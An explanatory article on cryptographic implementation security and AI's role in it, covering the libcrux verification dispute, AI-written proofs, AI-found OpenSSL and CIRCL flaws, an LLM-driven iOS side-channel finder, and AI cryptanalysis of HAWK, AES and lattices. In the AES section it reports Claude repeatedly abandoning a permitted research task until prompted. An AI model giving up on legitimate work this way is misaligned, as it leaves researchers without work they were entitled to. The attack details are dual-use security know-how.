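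EverCrypt's proofs apply only to its F* source. A user also has to trust F*, KaRaMeL, the C compiler and the operating system, and the C compiler can reintroduce a timing leak that F* had ruled out. *Unhackable Cryptography?* (Schneier on Security, 2019) called EverCrypt a cool project but objected to a magazine's description of it as "hacker-proof".

Large companies have since adopted the method for parts of their libraries. Apple has published its code for ML-KEM (the standard version of Kyber) and the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA, with proofs that the code follows NIST's standards. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar proofs for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3.

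### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen, a company that Bhargavan leads, makes libcrux, a Rust library that combines code from HACL* with newer code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In late 2025 users learned that libcrux gave wrong results on some machines, which had made decryption fail in part of the messaging app Signal. Nadim Kobeissi, of the security firm Symbolic Software, then began looking for more flaws. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, including nine in code that had no proof.

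One of the nine was in hpke-rs, which derived each message's nonce from a 32-bit counter. After 2^32 messages, about 4.3 billion, the counter returned to zero and the nonces repeated. With AES-GCM, a repeated nonce lets an attacker work out the authentication key and forge messages.

Bhargavan replied on 12 February 2026. He said that one of the recent bugs was in code he had written to substitute for a processor instruction, and that this code never ran on the machines he tested. He said another was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. He pointed out that libcrux was an early release, that its documentation listed which parts had proofs, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

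The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) described three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. (Cryspen spun off CE Labs in June, and later versions of Kobeissi's texts use the new company's name.) The simplest error is in the step that turns a message bit into a number, 0 for a 0 and 1,665 for a 1. The standard multiplies the bit by 3,329, divides by 2 and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round this way, a program adds half the divisor before dividing, which here is 1. The specification instead added 1,664, the right constant for the reverse step, which divides by 3,329.

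| Message bit | Specification | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 1,664)/2 = 832 | 0 |
| 1 | (3,329 + 1,664)/2 = 2,496 | 1,665 |

The running code used the correct constant, so users got the right answers. But the code did not match the specification, so nobody could have completed a proof that it did. The error had remained since August 2024 because Cryspen had configured F* to accept that part without checking it. Another of the three was a claim that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single bit. F* would have rejected it, but the default settings skipped slow proofs, and the project's table listed the file as fully verified.

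Symbolic Software sells security audits and was already in a dispute with Cryspen, which it says had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Bhargavan's claim also still holds if "bug" means a wrong answer from verified code, since the four errors Kobeissi places in the verified part (the fourth concerns ML-DSA) are in specifications and proofs. The two men disagree more directly about whether Cryspen ran its proofs. Bhargavan wrote that the company re-verifies all the code before accepting any change. Symbolic Software searched the project and found nothing that ever turned on the slow proofs. If that is right, Cryspen's "verified" code had proofs that no machine was routinely checking.

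Bhargavan said that Cryspen had begun rewriting its documentation to make it more precise. Cryspen's security notice on GitHub credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs the company fixed. Kobeissi later compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's library. He found the same kinds of gap in both, but the projects differed greatly in how they documented the gaps and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

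### Proofs written by AI systems

Formal verification has been rare mainly because few people can do it and it takes them years. Several groups reported in 2026 that language models had made it easier. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a signature library in C and an effort to prove both that the code follows its specification and that attackers can't forge signatures. The paper says this would have been prohibitively difficult until recently, and that the language models available in 2026 changed that. For *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software that includes post-quantum algorithms and a TLS 1.3 client. A checking program confirmed 49,280 statements about the code.

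An untrusted AI system can write such proofs because a separate program checks every step and rejects mistaken arguments. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used two AI provers on cryptographic code written for practical use. The core of Lean, a proof-checking system, had to accept each proof.

But the checker can't verify that the specification is right. An agent that wrote both the specification and the proof could correctly prove that a program adds 1,664 where the standard adds 1. People still have to compare the specification with the standard, which is less work than reading the code because specifications are usually much shorter. A proof that a program gives correct answers also doesn't cover how long the program takes to run.

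Proofs about the schemes themselves, like the one for Rabin's cipher, seem to be harder for AI systems. *ShannonProver* (2026) reports that even strong language models failed to write machine-checked versions. Its agents therefore work in stages, as human experts do, starting with a specification of the scheme and of what security means. Spitters's *CatCrypt* (2026) connects the two kinds of proof. The library covers the security of 172 protocols and constructions, and links the proofs for 110 of them to reference programs in Rust.

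### Languages, hardware and keys

Blessing and colleagues later concluded that memory-safe languages such as Rust would have prevented or lessened nearly half of the flaws in C and C++ libraries. These languages don't prevent logic errors, and Phoronix's *Rustls 0.23.46 Released With Four Security Fixes* lists some in rustls, a TLS library written in Rust. One flaw put connections' master secrets into debugging output, from which they could end up in log files.

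Hardware isolation keeps the private key in a separate chip or device that signs and decrypts on request, so a program that leaks its memory doesn't expose the key. But an attacker who takes over the server can still use the device to sign things, and the device itself may leak information, as the smart cards in Minerva did.

Regularly replacing keys, known as key rotation, limits how long a stolen key is useful and how many measurements an attacker can collect on one key. Brumley and Boneh's attack took about two hours, so changing the server's key every hour would have stopped it. Rotation doesn't help if the random number generator is faulty, because the new key is as guessable as the old one. It also doesn't protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded; that requires forward secrecy.

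*Hybrid* key exchange protects against the failure of one algorithm. The two sides agree on one secret with elliptic curves and another with a post-quantum method such as ML-KEM, then derive the session key from both. An attacker needs both secrets, so the connection stays private if someone breaks the mathematics of one method or finds a leak in its code. This works only if both sides use both methods. In another of the rustls flaws, a forged reply from a server could make a program offer only the elliptic-curve half in later connections. Anyone who recorded those connections could decrypt them if a large quantum computer became available.

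### Whether a computer has to leak

All of these defences reduce leakage or make it harder to use. In 2018 Daniel Bernstein argued that the laws of physics may make leakage impossible to eliminate. He was challenging supporters of quantum key distribution, who say that the laws of physics guarantee the secrecy of keys agreed by sending quantum particles. *Are quantum cryptographic security claims vacuous?* (Renes and Renner, 2020) sets out his argument in order to answer it.

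The two sides have to process the key in a physical device, and under Maxwell's equations, changing currents and charges disturb the electromagnetic field around them. An eavesdropper with a large enough array of radio receivers could in principle measure the disturbance and reconstruct the key. A metal shield would only scramble the signal. Bernstein concluded that the laws of physics, which are supposed to guarantee secrecy, might make it impossible. His reasoning would apply equally to a laptop running AES.

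Renes and Renner concede the point for classical physics, where they have "no counterargument". But they reply that real devices obey quantum physics, in which nobody can copy information without disturbing it. For example, an ion that stores a bit can be in state 0, state 1, or a combination of both, written 0 + 1. If radiation carries away a copy of the bit, the plus sign becomes random, and a later measurement will find 0 − 1 half the time. Anyone who tests the ion and keeps finding 0 + 1 knows that the bit hasn't leaked.

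They extend this to a whole computer in two steps.

1. By a theorem about information and disturbance, a device that carries out a quantum computation almost without error has leaked almost nothing about its input to its surroundings.
2. By the threshold theorems of quantum computing, error correction can make the errors of a whole computation as small as one likes, provided each basic operation is accurate enough and errors in different operations are nearly independent.

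A sufficiently accurate machine could therefore compute with a secret and leak as little as its owner wanted. For an ordinary calculation such as encryption, it would have to correct only the errors that turn 0 + 1 into 0 − 1, so it would not need to be a full quantum computer. Renes and Renner describe this correction as a form of masking.

The reply is a strong argument about what is possible, but it depends on some conditions. The owner must keep the attacker from interfering inside the laboratory. Errors in different operations must also be independent enough, which a few physicists doubt is possible. If they are right, large quantum computers wouldn't work either. Renes and Renner also accept that a future theory, such as one that includes gravity, might make leakage unavoidable.

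Nobody builds laptops or servers this way, so Bernstein's description still fits the machines people use. Renes and Renner note that the countermeasures he proposed only make the information harder to obtain. That can be enough in practice, because cutting the signal to a thousandth of its strength forces the attacker to take a million times as many measurements.

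## AI systems that find flaws in cryptographic code

Language models can search for flaws, in addition to writing proofs. The best public record of what they find comes from OpenSSL. Its developers decide whether a report describes a real security flaw, rate the flaw's severity, and publish who reported it and who fixed it. Five of their advisories, from September 2025 to August 2026, list 49 flaws, many of them reported by companies that use or build AI systems.

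### Twenty reports from one company

AISLE sells an automated system for finding and repairing software flaws. Its employees reported 20 of the flaws in the first three advisories. AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* describes a system that scans code, sorts the candidates, writes patches and tests them. The company says people choose the targets and supervise, and that they review the reports and patches on important projects. OpenSSL credits AISLE's employees by name, which confirms the flaws but not how much of the work the system did alone.

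AISLE says it found three of the four OpenSSL flaws disclosed in September 2025, all twelve in January 2026 and five of seven in April 2026. OpenSSL's advisories confirm the January and April figures. In September, OpenSSL (2025) listed only three flaws, all reported by AISLE. The fourth was probably a separate flaw in a command-line tool, which OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* rates Low.

Other people had already reported two of AISLE's five April flaws. OpenSSL received six reports of one of them, the first from the security firm Praetorian on 13 February and the last from AISLE on 30 March (OpenSSL, 2026). AISLE was therefore the first to report 18 of the 20 flaws, all within eight months.

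AISLE dates one of the flaws to 2009 and three others to between 1998 and 2000, so all four survived the scrutiny that followed Heartbleed.

### What the twenty flaws could do

OpenSSL rated one of the 20 High, three Moderate and 16 Low. The table sorts them by the worst effect that OpenSSL considered possible.

| Worst effect | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | April 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or exhausted memory | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
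| Other memory corruption | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Possible code execution | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Weakened encryption or verification, or a leaked key | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Most of the crashes happen because a message lacks an optional field or contains the wrong kind of data, and OpenSSL uses the field without checking. A crash can take a service offline, but it doesn't reveal a key.

One of these crashes scores 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, a widely used rating system, although OpenSSL rated it Low. The program reads up to 15 bytes too many but, unlike in Heartbleed, never outputs them. It crashes only if those bytes lie in memory that the program isn't allowed to read.

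The four flaws that might let an attacker run his own code are more serious, because someone who controls the program can usually read the keys in its memory. OpenSSL (2026) rated the worst of them High in January. When OpenSSL read a certain kind of encrypted message, used for example in email, it copied a value into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the value would fit. It did this before checking that the message was genuine, so the attacker needed no key. Whether he could do more than crash the program depended on the machine's protections. Two weeks after the fix, an engineer at another company pointed out that the same flaw affected a second type of message, and OpenSSL revised its description.

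Only three of the 20 affected the cryptography itself.

- The code for SM2, a Chinese signature standard, took a variable amount of time on 64-bit ARM processors, which might reveal the private key. AISLE measured a timing signal but did not try to recover a key over a network. OpenSSL doesn't directly support SM2 certificates in TLS, so most TLS servers were not at risk.
- One way of calling AES in a mode named OCB could leave the last 1 to 15 bytes of a message unencrypted and unauthenticated. An attacker could read those bytes or change them. TLS doesn't use OCB, and most programs call it through a different function that worked correctly.
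- With some signature schemes, a command-line tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file and reported success. Anyone could then alter the rest, and the same tool would still accept the signature.

At most one of the 20 flaws would have exposed a key, one would have exposed some plaintext, and two would have let altered data pass as genuine. These are three flaws in total, because the OCB flaw counts twice, and none of them threatened an ordinary connection to a website. A more generous count would include the four flaws that might have let an attacker run code, for a total of seven.

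Most of these flaws were absent from BoringSSL, Google's reduced copy of OpenSSL. It was unaffected by all three of the September flaws (BoringSSL, 2025) and several of the April ones (BoringSSL, 2026). Its developers had deleted some of the faulty code, and OpenSSL had added other errors after the two projects separated.

### Forged messages and a false root certificate

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and allowed only a few organisations to use it because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities. Alex Gaynor, who works at Anthropic, reported one of the April flaws, the 15-byte read, 63 days after AISLE did. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, AISLE co-founder Stanislav Fort guessed that Gaynor had used Mythos. OpenSSL's advisories don't name Mythos, so they don't show whether it found any particular flaw.

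AISLE took its lead of five flaws to one in April as evidence that a well-designed system of several models does better than a single powerful one. That claim is hard to maintain after the June advisory, in which OpenSSL (2026) credits Gaynor with reporting seven of the 18 flaws and AISLE with two. Neither count fairly tests the models, since the two companies searched at different times and perhaps for different things.

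Gaynor's seven differ sharply in kind from most of AISLE's. All of them affect cryptography directly.

| What OpenSSL did wrong | What an attacker might do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Let a message choose an unsuitable cipher or a one-byte authentication tag | Decrypt a message or alter it unnoticed | Moderate |
| Ignored the nonce in one way of using AES-OCB | Learn about plaintexts and forge messages | Moderate |
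| Accepted a one-byte authentication key for files that hold certificates and keys | Pass off a forged file once in 256 attempts | Low |
| Revealed whether an RSA message was well formed | Decrypt messages and forge signatures | Low |
| Used the wrong certificate when checking a replacement root | Install a false root certificate | Low |
| Trusted the other party's parameter in one form of Diffie–Hellman | Recover a private key | Low |
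| Never computed the authentication tag for some empty messages | Forge an empty message and the unencrypted data attached to it | Low |

The fourth is Bleichenbacher's 1998 oracle, this time in the code for encrypted messages rather than TLS. The last resembles Java's blank signatures, because one of the affected ciphers accepted an all-zero tag with any key.

A program trusts a root certificate without further evidence, so a false one is about the worst kind of forgery. When an organisation replaced its root certificate, OpenSSL was supposed to check that the old one had signed the new one, but a typing mistake put the wrong variable name in the code and made the check useless. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because the attacker first needed the credentials of a registration authority, which approves certificate requests.

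The other flaws had similar restrictions. Several affected only programs that used rare ciphers or called functions in unusual ways, and OpenSSL knew of no application that exposed the Bleichenbacher oracle to a remote attacker. Other people had reported two of the seven before Gaynor did, including the most serious, which was reported 36 days earlier. But the list shows that AI-assisted searches can find errors in cryptographic logic as well as crashes like the many AISLE found.

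Gaynor sent all seven reports on 16 and 17 April, which suggests a deliberate search for cryptographic errors. It is unclear how much of the work he did himself. The June advisory names Claude for only one flaw, a memory error rated High that Thai Duong of the security firm Calif.io reported "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research".

The searches did not find every such error. In August, OpenSSL (2026) announced that two more ciphers could accept an empty message without checking its tag, through a different function. Billy Brumley, a university researcher, had reported the flaw in July, three months after Gaynor reported the similar one. Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, reported two of the advisory's other flaws, which could only cause crashes.

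### Seven bugs in CIRCL

Cloudflare publishes CIRCL, an experimental library of post-quantum algorithms and other advanced cryptography. It is written in Go, a memory-safe language, so an AI system searching it for flaws has to look mainly for mistakes in the mathematics.

*AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes seven such mistakes. Chaliasos and Pham work at zkSecurity, which audits cryptographic code and is building an AI auditor called zkao. They tried general-purpose models with a simple prompt, then with written guidance from the company's experts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found five of the seven with this guidance, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 found one. Zkao found the remaining one, and its current version can reproduce all seven.

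People at zkSecurity checked each finding before reporting it, and Cloudflare has fixed them all. Of the two companies' ratings, those in the first column come from the AI systems.

| Bug | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Access control in attribute-based encryption | Critical | Critical |
| Missing check on combined signatures | Medium | High |
| Rounding errors in shared RSA keys | Critical | Low |
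| Numbers too large for 64 bits in shared RSA keys | High | Medium |
| A proof whose security level the prover could choose | High | Low |
| A proof check that ignored a number's sign | High | Low |
| A skipped check on a pre-shared key | Medium | Medium |

The worst bug was in attribute-based encryption, in which the sender encrypts a file for anyone who satisfies a rule, instead of for a named person. A hospital might require the reader to be "a doctor AND in cardiology". To enforce an AND, the program splits a secret into shares so that a reader needs all of them. A mistake in one line of the CIRCL code that made these shares broke the access control completely, so people who didn't satisfy the rule could read the file.

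The second worst flaw concerned BLS signatures, which many signers can combine into one short signature. In the basic version of the scheme, the verifier must check that all the signed messages are different, because otherwise a dishonest signer can make it appear that someone else signed too. CIRCL's code lacked this check. As with Java's missing range check, ordinary tests would not have revealed the flaw.

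The AI systems found these bugs but misjudged the severity of most of them. Their ratings matched Cloudflare's for two of the seven, were too high for four and were too low for the BLS bug. Their largest error was on the rounding bug. CIRCL can split an RSA key among several people so that a set number of them must cooperate to sign. It uses Shamir's method, which hides the secret in a formula and gives each person one of the formula's values. If the secret is 5 and the formula is 5 + 3x, the first two people get 8 and 11, and together they can work out the formula and recover the 5. If the program rounds the 11 to 12, they find 4 + 4x and recover 4 instead.

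CIRCL rounded in this way because it computed powers of x in a format that holds only 53 significant bits. With 100 people, of whom 27 must cooperate, it needed numbers as large as 100^26, so it produced shares that didn't work. This is a serious fault in a signing program, but an attacker gains little from it, and Cloudflare thought it unlikely to arise.

Rating a bug's severity too low is more worrying than rating it too high, which only wastes time, because a team that works down a long list from the top may never reach an underrated bug. The systems produced "many candidate findings", which Chaliasos and Pham write "are cheap while trustworthy reports are not". They don't say how many findings there were, so readers can't calculate the rate of false alarms.

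zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes a second audit, in which zkao examined OpenVM, software that produces proofs that a computer ran a program correctly. zkao found a critical error in an accompanying library for pairings, the operation on elliptic curves that BLS verification uses. The error allowed a dishonest prover to "prove" any equation between pairings, even a false one. OpenVM's developers have fixed this error too.

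### An agent that looks for side channels

All these searches mainly involved reading code for errors. Side channels are harder to find this way, because someone usually has to measure the running system. Of AISLE's 20 reports, only the one on SM2 involved a side channel.

*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAgent, a system that automates much of that work. It targets the iPhone's operating system, iOS, and looks for private activities rather than cryptographic keys. An iPhone app can't look inside another app, but it can get general figures from the system, such as memory and network use, which change when the user opens an app or visits a website.

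SCAgent works in three stages.

1. An agent uses an app as a person would, and a language model picks out actions that would reveal something private, such as planning a trip or recording health data. Agents for Android are more mature, so the researchers ran this stage on the Android versions of apps and then made all their measurements on iPhones.
2. A language model reads the system's documentation and proposes measurements that might give these actions away. A verifier checks that the measurement exists, that an ordinary app can make it, and that it really differs between actions. The reasons for rejection go back to the model, which tries again.
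3. A classifier that has already learned from other data is given a few recordings of each action and learns to tell them apart.

The verifier matters because the model often proposes things that don't exist or that no ordinary app could measure. The classifier needs far fewer recordings than a conventional one, which might need 1,000 recordings of each of 1,000 actions, or a million in all, for every channel.

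The system found 39 previously unreported ways to measure activity, across 24 parts of iOS. The researchers then tested how often an attacker could identify the app or website in use. The main tests used 100 apps and 100 websites, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time.

| Test | Apps identified | Websites identified |
|---|---|---|
| Older iOS, all channels | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| Older iOS, without previously known channels | 95.0% | 90.1% |
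| iOS 26.4.2 | 82.0% | 96.5% |

The middle row is the most informative because it shows that the attack would have worked nearly as well if Apple had blocked every channel in the earlier literature. The attack improved on the best previous one by only 4 percentage points for apps and 3 for websites. The 82% in the last row comes from a much smaller set of recordings than the other app results. Apple received the findings in January 2026 and was still examining them when the researchers wrote their paper.

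The attacker has to get the victim to install an app that keeps running in the background. SCAgent also doesn't attempt the attacks that have exposed keys through caches, power use or radiation. Xu and colleagues say the general procedure could extend to them, but would need new measurement methods, noise models and feasibility checks. Their results don't show that an agent could find a new flaw like Minerva or KyberSlash, although having a model propose leaks and confirming them by measurement seems well suited to the task.

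### The people who read the reports

A maintainer may need hours to disprove a false report that took almost no effort to send. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, complained in July 2025 that about 20% of the reports to its reward scheme were worthless AI output. Only 5% of that year's reports described real vulnerabilities. The scheme had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws since 2019, but Stenberg announced in January 2026 that it would end.

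AISLE, which recounts this, had reported five genuine vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg has also praised the better AI tools and credited them with several hundred bug fixes. AI produced both his worst reports and some of his best, and he still had to read them all to find the good ones.

Correct reports also create work when several people send the same one. In OpenSSL's September and January advisories, 1 of 15 flaws had independent reports from more than one source. In the next three advisories, 13 of 34 did. Better tools may not be the only reason for the increase, because most reporters don't state whether they used AI, and more people may have started looking. Whatever the reason, an attacker could also find a flaw that three honest researchers find within a few weeks, which makes the delay before a fix more dangerous.

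For the 20 flaws AISLE reported, OpenSSL typically announced a fix about 45 days after the report, and in one case after 138 days. Part of that time was spent waiting, because OpenSSL collects fixes and publishes them together. AISLE's employees wrote or helped write the fixes for ten of the flaws, and Fort says the company's AI system generated those fixes. OpenSSL's developers still reviewed them. The developers also use the system to check proposed changes, and AISLE says the system caught several memory errors in 2025 before they reached a release.

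The June fix for the Bleichenbacher oracle does not reach users of OpenSSL 3.0, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2, because it depends on a defence that those older versions lack. The OpenSSL project decided not to add the defence to them because it would change how RSA decryption behaves and could break programs that rely on the current behaviour.

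## AI attacks on the mathematics of cryptography

Developers can patch an implementation flaw, such as a wrong variable name in OpenSSL, but they can't patch a mathematical problem that turns out to be easy. A fast way to factor large numbers, or to get d from dG, would work against every program that relies on that problem being hard, however well written the program is. Shamir's rule that attackers bypass cryptography therefore holds only while these problems remain hard. In 2026, AI systems joined the search for weaknesses in the mathematics and found attacks that people had missed.

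### A symmetry in HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster way to recover private keys in HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years, and NIST was considering it for a standard.

A HAWK private key is a set of vectors, or lists of whole numbers, that generate a lattice. The public key reveals only their lengths and the angles between them. For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1) generate the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. Their public key would be the squared lengths, 5 and 2, and the product 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. Anyone can find two-dimensional vectors that fit these numbers by trying a few, but HAWK uses hundreds of dimensions, where there are far too many candidates to try.

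The attack uses a symmetry, which is a way of moving a lattice so that every point lands on a lattice point. For example, a square grid looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that a less obvious kind of symmetry would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they had not determined whether HAWK's lattice had one. Mythos found one in HAWK's lattice that the attack can use.

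The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the computation needed to recover a key. The Hacker News (2026) reports the estimates for the two larger sizes, which are in elementary logic operations.

| Version | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

HAWK's designers had offered the smallest version as a challenge to attackers, not for real use. The new attack recovers one of its keys in a few hours. If the estimates are right, a key that now takes three hours would previously have taken about 23,000 years on the same machines. Breaking HAWK-512 is still impractical because it would take 2^108 operations, or ten million years at 10^18 operations a second.

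Anthropic described the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, although the exponents in its own estimates fell by 28% to 41%. The computation the attack requires still grows exponentially with key size, so longer keys would restore the lost security. But doubling the key size would have removed most of the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction, and its designers withdrew it soon after the announcement.

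The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Several copies of Mythos worked together, reading published papers and running experiments. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then made it work. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

People have broken candidates for standards before. One was SIKE, which the Hertzbleed researchers had attacked through its running time. A mathematical attack later broke it in an hour on a laptop. The attack on HAWK differs mainly in how little expert labour it needed.

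### Seven rounds of AES

AES scrambles each block of data by repeating a series of steps called a round. With a 128-bit key, it uses ten rounds. Cryptanalysts often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos improved the best attack of its type on seven rounds.

These attacks belong to a family called *meet-in-the-middle*. In the simplest case, a cipher encrypts a message with one two-digit key and then encrypts the result with another. Trying every pair of keys would take 10,000 attempts, but a meet-in-the-middle attack takes 200 calculations. The attacker encrypts a known message with each of the 100 possible first keys and stores the results in a table, then decrypts its ciphertext with each of the 100 possible second keys and looks for a match.

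The attacks on AES are more elaborate, but they also save time by building a large table. At one stage of the previous attack, the attacker didn't know a certain byte and had to do a separate lookup for each of its 256 possible values. Mythos found a "fingerprint" of the data that stays the same whatever the byte is, so one lookup is enough.

For a simpler example, suppose the table contains 5, 9, 6, and the attacker sees 12, 16, 13, which is the same sequence shifted by an unknown amount. He could try every shift, but if he stores the differences between neighbours, which are 4 and −3 in both sequences, he can find the match without knowing the shift.

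The fingerprint takes longer to compute than the original data, which offsets some of the saving. With other improvements, the attack was between 200 and 800 times faster than its predecessor, depending on how one measures running time.

The attack is still impractical against real systems, even if they used the weakened cipher. The attacker must get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages that the attacker chooses, all under the same key. At a billion messages a second, that would take about 10^15 years. Faster computation doesn't reduce the number of messages needed.

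Claude's first attempts failed because it kept concluding that AES was too well studied to attack. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on the problem and need prompting, and Claude rewrote its instructions to look for new ideas. The researcher then set seven rounds as the target, and Claude found the main idea after three more days and three short messages of encouragement. Two of Anthropic's researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the attack was correct.

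### Messy ciphers and structured problems

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He considered the HAWK result much more important than the AES result. The HAWK attack used no fundamentally new mathematics but applied known tools more thoroughly, which he thinks AI systems are well suited to do. He called the AES result a modest improvement on a 2013 attack and doubted that anyone could be sure of the speed-up, because nobody can run an attack that needs 2^89 cipher operations.

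Green expects symmetric ciphers such as AES to resist AI better than public-key schemes. The designer of a symmetric cipher doesn't need elegant mathematics and can scramble the data in any way that is quick to do and hard to undo without the key. A public-key scheme needs a problem that is easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse, except for someone who holds a secret, such as the primes p and q in RSA. Only a handful of such problems are known. Green thinks too few researchers have studied them, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

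HAWK fits this argument, since the attack used regularity from the scheme's mathematical structure. Anthropic's preliminary results on other symmetric ciphers fit it less well. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds, and the best earlier attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps of work. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages, about a billion, and can finish within an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent.

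Neither attack works against the full cipher, and Anthropic had not published the details. But the LEA result is a far larger improvement than the AES result, which suggests that a cipher's resistance to AI depends partly on how thoroughly people have studied it. Anthropic warns that some less-studied ciphers now in use might have weaknesses that language models could soon find. Anthropic and researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin have built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for measuring how well language models can attack them.

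Green also thought the timing was fortunate. Much of the world is replacing RSA and elliptic curves anyway, so AI systems can test the replacements before everyone depends on them. His worst case is that AI systems undermine every mathematical problem proposed as a basis for public-key cryptography. Cryptographers use the name "Minicrypt" for a world in which symmetric encryption works but public-key encryption is impossible. People there could still encrypt a file with a shared key, but two strangers would have no way to agree on a key over a public network.

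### A long-held hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems challenged the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption computer scientists had used since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each letter in a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" so that every condition holds. With n letters there are 2^n combinations, and the hypothesis is that even the best method takes an amount of work that grows exponentially with n.

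OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its internal models had found a method that beats the limit set by the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that the proof-checking program Lean had accepted the proof, but that outside experts, including two of the hypothesis's originators, had not yet examined it. Hours later, Anthropic published its own refutation, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

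Both methods are purely theoretical, and OpenAI told one of the reviewers it was reasonably sure that neither broke any encryption. But if the proofs are right, hundreds of papers relied on a false assumption because nobody had found a counterexample, which is also why people trust the assumptions behind cryptography.

### A quantum attack slower than guessing

A month later, Anthropic published an attack on the problems behind ML-KEM, the standard version of Kyber, and the signature standard ML-DSA. ML-KEM hides its secret in equations with small errors. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, the arithmetic is modulo 23, and the public key contains these equations:

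4x + 7y = 2

9x + 2y = 13

The correct right-hand sides are 1 and 14, but the owner added 1 to the first and subtracted 1 from the second. Anyone who solves the equations as written gets the wrong answer, x = 2 and y = 9. With hundreds of unknowns, the best known attacks treat the problem as a search for a nearby point in a lattice.

In an *unstructured* lattice scheme, every multiplier in the equations is independent of the others. ML-KEM and ML-DSA save time and space by using *structured* lattices, which arrange the multipliers in blocks whose rows are shifted copies of one another. If the first row of a small block is 4, 7, 1, the next two are −1, 4, 7 and −7, −1, 4. The first row determines the rest, and an attacker might be able to exploit that regularity.

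Anthropic released four papers on lattices on 30 November, all based on results from an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which eventually grows far more slowly than an exponential, though faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Such an algorithm can still be useless at practical sizes, as two made-up formulas show.

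| Size n | Exponential method, 2^(n/4) | Quasi-polynomial method, 2^((log₂ n)³) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^512 |
| 4,096 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,728 |
| 65,536 | 2^16,384 | 2^4,096 |

The second method is better only in the last row. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if its advantage appears only at sizes no one will ever use.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers, used that word for Anthropic's attack. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports the group's estimate that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the lowest security levels of the two standards. ML-KEM gives the two sides a 256-bit key, so guessing it would take at most 2^256 attempts. The attack would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

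The result matters more for future designs. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), the group found that enlarging the blocks would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks instead. The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and considers it an open question whether any improvement could threaten the standards. It also mentioned separate attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis but run only slightly faster than exponential time.

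Anthropic's other three papers support the security of unstructured lattices. The company said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, but The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) quotes the company as still counting ML-KEM and ML-DSA among "the strongest public key algorithms available".

The review group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far less effort than the new attack requires. It also advised choosing the highest security level a system can support, using hybrid schemes, and designing software so that its owners can replace an algorithm quickly.

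### What people have checked

Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key, but the lattice attack can't be tested this way because the machine it needs doesn't exist.

Anthropic published Lean versions of its lattice proofs. Lean confirms that each proof establishes its formal statement, but someone must still compare that statement with the claim it is meant to express, as the libcrux dispute showed. Martin reports that only AI models had done this. As of 1 December, no independent mathematicians had checked the proofs. The review group had access to the results from 16 November but called its statement an initial assessment.

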